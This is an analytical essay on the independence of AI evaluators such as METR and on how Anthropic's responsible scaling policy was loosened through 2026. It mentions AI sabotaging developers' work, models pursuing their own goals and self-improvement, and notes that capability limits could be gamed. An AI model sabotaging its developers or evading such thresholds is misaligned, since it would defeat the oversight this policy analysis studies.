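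An assessor's ties to a rival of the company it evaluates can also create a conflict of interest. Goodfire, which OpenAI named as an embedded assessor in November 2026, had taken an investment from Anthropic the year before. The AEF-1 conditions would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but they forbid control only by the company under evaluation. Bak-Coleman notes that the announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Two American heart associations are stricter about such ties in their guidelines, letting a panel member linked to a competing drug's maker join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

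### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting company Accenture. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. That is at least $200 million a year each, nearly three times what METR raised in 2026. Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said it would pay for the evaluations directly, but conceded in the same announcement that the money ought to come from a pooled fund or from government, neither of which yet existed for this purpose.

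A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. Its criteria for evaluators included holding no equity in the company they evaluate and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR meets the criteria on equity and money more easily than Accenture, which has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic because Anthropic pays and supplies it. METR depends on Anthropic for access, but so would any outside evaluator without a legal right to it.

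Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, desks and access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stressed that the company could not veto what they published. However, Anthropic kept the right to remove some sensitive information.

Two reviews from that autumn show how much the terms matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic block publication entirely. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments without altering any conclusion. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, under terms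 that let it tell readers whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster.

The November team had seen far more confidential data than Jurkovic and colleagues, who had worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so there was more to remove. The extra redactions therefore don't show that METR had less freedom in November. If the company has no veto, METR can publish its conclusion, but redactions on that scale stop anyone else from checking it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which at least shows readers where they have to take its word.

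METR has criticised Anthropic's risk reporting. In May, METR (2026) judged that one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research. It found that a staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

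Gyges's account does not easily explain findings like these, since friends drawing nonprofit salaries would have found it easier to approve the reports. The findings do not settle the question, because criticising a company's reasoning harms it less than telling it to stop, and an evaluator who wanted to keep its access might criticise freely up to that point. METR has not yet published an assessment concluding that Anthropic had to halt, and nobody outside can tell whether that is because no halt was warranted.

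### What industry money does to research

Nobody seems to have measured whether AI evaluators with ties to a company judge it more favorably. The best-known study of corporate money in AI, *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021) by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compares large technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. Among the computer science professors at four leading universities whose funding they could trace, more than half had received money directly from a large technology company. They argue that such money improves a company's public image and influences which questions scientists study. But they did not compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded professors, so the study does not measure how much funding affects those conclusions.

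*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers on medical research. Studies sponsored by a drug or device manufacturer were 27 percent more likely than other studies to report favourable results, and 34 percent more likely to reach favourable conclusions. If 60 of every 100 other studies reached favourable conclusions, about 80 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Standard checks of trial quality did not explain the gap, so checking a study's methods for errors would probably not reveal the cause.

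Sorting may explain part of the gap. Manufacturers tend to pay for large trials of drugs they already have reason to think will work, just as funders pick people whose views they share. But sponsors can also choose a weak comparison drug or leave disappointing trials unpublished, and an AI company can similarly influence results by choosing which evaluators to invite and which models to show them.

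The percentages, which describe studies that a product's maker paid for, don't transfer to AI evaluations. Accenture's and Apollo's positions are closest to this, though Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result. METR takes no fee from the labs it evaluates, but they could still influence it through access, friendships and possible future jobs, which the review did not measure. There are also too few comparable AI evaluations by people without ties to the labs to calculate a ratio.

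A drug maker wants to hear that its drug works, but it is unclear which results an AI company would consider favourable. In its November assessment, METR warned about how fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and an investor could read that finding as good news.

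## Anthropic drops its pause commitment, 2026

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors in early November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its responsible scaling policy for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to stop training if it reached a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, had removed that commitment.

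The rewrite is a good test of why others had supported if-then commitments. METR and GovAI had promoted or accepted them for years, and Anthropic was the best-known company making them. If the nonprofits had mostly been deferring to Anthropic, they should have adopted its new position and repeated its reasons.

### Loosening before the rewrite

Anthropic had removed much of the detail in its 2023 policy before February. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the changes. It took effect on 8 July and was still the latest version when Cotra wrote in November.

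In version 2.0 of its policy (October 2024), Anthropic dropped the sixfold safety margin that the fictional Larkfield copied, because the science of testing could not yet support a precise figure. It also extended the longest interval between tests from three months to six, saying that frequent testing had left its teams too little time to improve their methods. Autonomous replication, METR's main example in 2023, became a "checkpoint" that required more tests but no longer required ASL-3 safeguards.

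Anthropic also listed four ways it had fallen short of its own rules in the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without amending the policy, left basic prompting techniques out of some tests, and run one set of tests that was not designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case. Reporting even a three-day delay shows that the company was checking its compliance, but it also responded to the shortfalls by relaxing two of the four rules.

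In version 2.1 of its policy (March 2025), Anthropic withdrew the promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Habryka had called this promise an IOU. Anthropic said that dangerous abilities don't naturally come in discrete levels, and that it would instead review its whole list of thresholds at each upgrade.

In version 2.2, dated 14 May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft of model weights by sophisticated insiders or by insiders whom a state had compromised. It argued that the threat from weapons advice came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a universal way around the filters was more likely to cause this than an employee stealing the weights. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic relaxed the standard in the same month that it activated ASL-3 and had to meet it.

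### A threshold that nobody could confirm

Anthropic first moved up a safety level in May 2025, when it activated ASL-3 without knowing whether any model had crossed the threshold. When it announced version 3.0, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the result was also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished.

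A trial at Larkfield shows how this can happen. The company gives 20 novices its model and 20 others only a search engine, then asks both groups to do a harmless task that stands in for weapons work. Six succeed with the model and three without it. The model may have doubled the success rate, but even if it made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour more than a fifth of the time. Larkfield could settle the matter with a few hundred volunteers, but by then its customers would have stopped using that model.

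When Anthropic couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it acted as if the model had. This worked fairly well as an internal rule, and the company says that to comply it built increasingly accurate classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's answers. The rule worked much less well as a public warning. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to show governments and competitors, but few people will accept new burdens because a company is unsure whether its model has crossed one.

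According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers failed to cover conversations with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. The gap was still open in February 2026, when Anthropic cited ASL-3 as proof that such safeguards were feasible. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August, in one of the reports that version 3.0 had introduced.

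### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.4 of its scaling policy has four thresholds, each with a plan for the company and a recommendation for the industry.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| AI significantly helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 protections or improve on them | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
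| AI replaces the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need for new weapons | Extend protections of that strength to more uses; advise policymakers on detecting the threat | The same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security good enough to stop most states |
| Developers rely heavily on AI that could sabotage their work | Describe the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring in public reports | A strong argument that the AI will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
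| AI automates or dramatically accelerates research | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, tests of the models' values, better red teaming | Protection against top-tier states and malicious insiders, including the chief executive |

The old promise to keep risk acceptable survives mainly in the right-hand column. Anthropic says that it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations unilaterally.

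To push itself forward, the company now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which it grades its own progress. These are not hard commitments, but Anthropic says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it can't be reached. By April it had launched the security projects it had set as one goal, and had replaced that goal with more detailed ones. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October it completed another, an automated way of finding holes in its weapons filters that was meant to match everything outside bounty hunters had found. The target date was January 2027, and Anthropic had been only moderately confident of succeeding. So the goals can be difficult, although Anthropic chooses them and decides when it has met them.

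Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Staff must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, say whether the benefits justify it, and admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models pose just as much. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong to be sceptical of these reports, because Anthropic was disclosing alarming things it could have kept to itself.

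Anthropic gave less explanation for two changes. Williams and Freund noticed that the policy no longer included radiological and nuclear risks, or mentioned cyber operations, which Anthropic had previously had under "active assessment". They guessed that the company no longer thought these likely to cause a catastrophe. Six months later, OpenAI's Astra reached the critical level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's framework.

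The second change concerned AI R&D-4, an older threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk that the model would pursue goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that this was becoming harder to rule out and the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Instead of relying on that judgement, it wrote a report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered much of what the rule would have required. Two weeks after the February statement, the rewrite replaced the threshold with a higher one, which removed the old rule just as Anthropic was finding it hard to say that the rule did not apply.

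### From escape clause to starting point

The escape clause that critics attacked in 2023 grew with each major version of the policy until Anthropic no longer needed it.

| Text | When the company may use weaker safeguards | What it owes in return |
|---|---|---|
| METR's suggestion, 2023 | It judges the risk from competitors unacceptably high and has exhausted other remedies | Tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its own scaling is unsafe |
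| Version 1.0, 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards an imminent catastrophe that AI could help prevent | Consult governments |
| Version 2.0, 2024 | Any other developer has passed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government |
| Version 3.0, 2026 | Whenever rivals don't match the industry recommendations and Anthropic has no clear lead | Explain any reliance on comparisons with rivals; get approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |

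As Williams and Freund put it, the old policy started from strong safeguards and let Anthropic lower them if competitors were careless, while the new one starts with weaker safeguards and raises them only if competitors are careful or Anthropic is well ahead. The difference matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing. Under version 2.0, the strict rule applied unless Anthropic had a reason to relax it. Now Anthropic needs strong evidence before the strict rule applies, and the company says it will often lack the information.

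Anthropic kept two of its commitments to delay, and both apply only to AI that has reached the research threshold. Under one, if every competitor that has such a model or is close to having one can make a strong argument that the risks are contained, Anthropic will delay until it can do the same. The commitment doesn't apply if even one of those competitors can't. If there were four of them, each with an independent 80 percent chance of having good safeguards and being able to prove it, the chance that all four did would be 41 percent.

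The other commitment applies when Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon build such a model. Anthropic then promises to delay until it can make the argument itself, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic stopped while six months ahead, competitors could catch up during the delay and the commitment would end, so the pause would probably last no longer than the lead.

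In version 3.1, after readers asked, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. Every company has that freedom, but readers in 2023 had been told to expect an obligation to pause.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic argued that the danger depends on what all developers do. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the best models. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

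Anthropic gave three reasons for acting in February. First, ambiguous test results weakened the public case for caution. Second, the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, so it had not taken the action that was supposed to follow a crossed threshold. Third, one company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place alone. Anthropic's example was SL5, a RAND security standard meant to stop the most capable intelligence services. RAND had described meeting that standard as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought that would go against the purpose of the policy.

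The ambiguity does little to justify the change, since Anthropic had already handled an ambiguous threshold by taking precautions. The SL5 example is a level too high. The next step under the old policy was SL4, which would protect the weights from theft by states, and Anthropic moved SL4 into its recommendations. The argument about competitors is much stronger, but version 2.0 already had an escape clause for that case.

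Williams and Freund report Anthropic's view that a threshold that triggers a pause gives a company a reason not to admit reaching it. The AI R&D-4 episode fits this view well. If this incentive is real, a pause commitment may produce better safeguards but also more creative interpretations of the tests, while companies without one may be more honest about risk.

### Was it a promise?

Williams and Freund were rather negative about the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the commitment and paused, falling behind. It could have kept the commitment but used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small. Or it could drop the commitment and say so. They preferred the last option, together with the Roadmap and the Risk Reports, to a commitment that would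 not be kept.

But the temptation remains under the course they preferred. Anthropic can still justify going ahead by pointing to its rivals, although it must then explain its decision at length and get the board's approval. Those requirements give it a small incentive to conclude instead that the absolute risk is low.

They still objected that a pause would have been a credible signal that might have moved governments, whereas a report that admits to unacceptable risk and defends the release anyway will get far less attention. If Anthropic really thinks only collective action can work, they argued, it should lobby harder for regulation. It could also have promised minimum spending on its safety goals, or a board vote before releasing models above a certain level. They added that other companies might drop their own pause commitments without publishing the reports. OpenAI, at least, was still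 applying a version of its own halting rule that August.

GovAI's analysts reached a conclusion close to Anthropic's and accepted its main argument, but this was not necessarily deference. GovAI's 2024 grading rubric had already marked companies down for promises they might be unable to keep, so the reasoning predates Anthropic's rewrite of its policy. The analysts also said they had never thought a pause likely, so they lost little when Anthropic withdrew the promise and could more easily welcome its candour.

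Mowshowitz was less forgiving. He thanked Anthropic for announcing in advance that it would not keep its commitments, but said it had broken promises people had relied on and made it harder for labs and governments to trust one another later. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky said he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had any faith in the policy.

Williams and Freund quote Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, as saying its biggest change was the departure from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. "Implied" is too weak, because Anthropic still states in its published changelog that version 2.0 maintained "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it, although the escape clause had always made the promise conditional.

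In 2023, Habryka distinguished between forecasts and promises. If Anthropic was forecasting that it would pause, it updated that forecast honestly, but if it was promising to pause, it broke the promise, and giving notice made that less bad but still wrong. Anthropic called it a "commitment", which favours reading it as a promise.

Hubinger was right in 2023 that companies would more readily accept strict rules for models that did not exist yet. But Anthropic withdrew the rules as those models came closer to existing, which was the stage his critics had worried about.

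### METR checks the lab's arithmetic

In its first Risk Report, published with the rewrite, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR then published a second version of its review, covering changes that Anthropic planned to make in response, and reached the same conclusion. It promised another version if the final text differed significantly.

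METR did not take the format of risk reports from Anthropic either, since it had announced its own work on risk assessment in November 2025, three months before version 3.0. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Both organisations were moving from thresholds towards overall judgements of risk at about the same time, which looks more like a common origin than copying.

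By autumn, they disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached the research threshold, which the company had defined three times in five months. In February the threshold was AI that could compress two years of progress into one. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in the models' overall abilities, not the productivity of its researchers. In July it excluded cases in which AI only offset a slowdown elsewhere, leaving overall progress no faster. METR's later review used 15 July, a week after that change, as its reference date.

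Version 3.4 gives an example of what doubling the rate of progress would mean. Suppose that in an ordinary year a developer triples both its training computation and the efficiency of its algorithms, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. If computation still only triples, the algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, extended the calculation to labour. Researchers also need computation for experiments, so if labour and experiments matter about equally, the extra labour must be roughly the square of the extra algorithmic progress. She therefore estimated a four- to ninefold boost to labour. Because later improvements are harder to find, she guessed that the boost was now about tenfold. Anthropic's staff were informally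 reporting about twelvefold.

This is why the April clarification mattered so much. If the threshold had meant doubling researchers' productivity, Anthropic would have crossed it long before it doubled the pace of progress.

In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic said AI had greatly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version that METR had read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

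On 5 November, METR wrote that the July models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. In a companion assessment that day, the METR team that had examined Anthropic's internal data estimated that improvement was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That range alone doesn't show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

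Anthropic redacted the evidence that might have narrowed it. According to Cotra, the missing material includes the reasons for thinking that AI, not extra staff or computation, is keeping up the pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress again. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The public mostly gets an index of benchmark scores that includes Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that without those models, one can still argue that the rate hasn't changed apart from a single jump.

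METR's conclusion also contradicted what some of its own people had believed. Mowshowitz reports that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. They changed their minds after seeing the data and ended up more alarmed than Anthropic had been in public. Friendship with the lab or dependence on it doesn't explain that very well. However, the data came from Anthropic, and METR could see it only with the company's permission.

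Cotra concluded from the assessment and the policy's wording that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Four days later, in an amended securities filing dated 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met. It based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy counts both observed and expected progress, so the declaration followed the rules. This reasoning also let Anthropic declare the threshold met without accepting Cotra's claim about its present progress. The timing suggests that METR's work had some influence, but Anthropic had already said in its first filing that the threshold might be close.

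*Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish news item based on Financial Times reporting, said that Anthropic had activated part of its responsible scaling policy. It also said that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. Under version 1.0 of the policy, an equivalent declaration would have raised the question of a pause. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to carry out its own plans for the threshold and to get an outside review of any Risk Report whose public version leaves out important information. Anthropic must delay only if it is clearly ahead or all its closest competitors are careful.

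### A pause without a promise

On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It did so nine months after giving up the obligation to pause, which gives Karnofsky's defenders a fair point. But the 2023 commitment covered training as well as release, and it stated in advance what would end a pause. Under a halt to general release, Anthropic can still build such models and use them internally, and METR had been warning since January 2025 that a model can be dangerous before its public release.

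Amodei (2026) announced this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, and gave no test for deciding this. But he now wanted the industry to slow down, and proposed that legislation include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a way to pace the most advanced AI. Anthropic had already asked labs, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their successors, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

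That same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that the labs agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Before passing each limit, a lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, and the limits would change over time (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

This proposal is an if-then commitment in nearly its original form, made nine months after Habryka declared such commitments dead. Unlike a responsible scaling policy, it is a joint promise, which addresses Anthropic's main reason for dropping its old one. If every other leading lab made the promise and proved that it was keeping it, Anthropic's own policy would require the company to match them. But the proposal did not settle who would judge whether safeguards were adequate. Because the labs can revise the limits together, they could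 also all agree to loosen them, as Anthropic loosened its own thresholds.

The trigger also differs. Karnofsky's tripwires described particular dangers, such as a novice making a weapon, while OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives it a one-in-five chance has a perplexity of 5. Perplexity is much easier to measure than a model's ability to help a terrorist, so using it would mostly remove the ambiguity that troubled Anthropic in biology. But like the compute thresholds that GovAI's researchers considered in 2024, it measures danger only indirectly.

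Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own figures on the measure and offered to collaborate. He objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that labs could easily game it, and that it would push them towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. A lab could stay under the limit on predicting text while making its model far better at everything else. Karnofsky had the same difficulty in July 2023, when he gave up on a common standard partly because nobody could define a "bigger" system.
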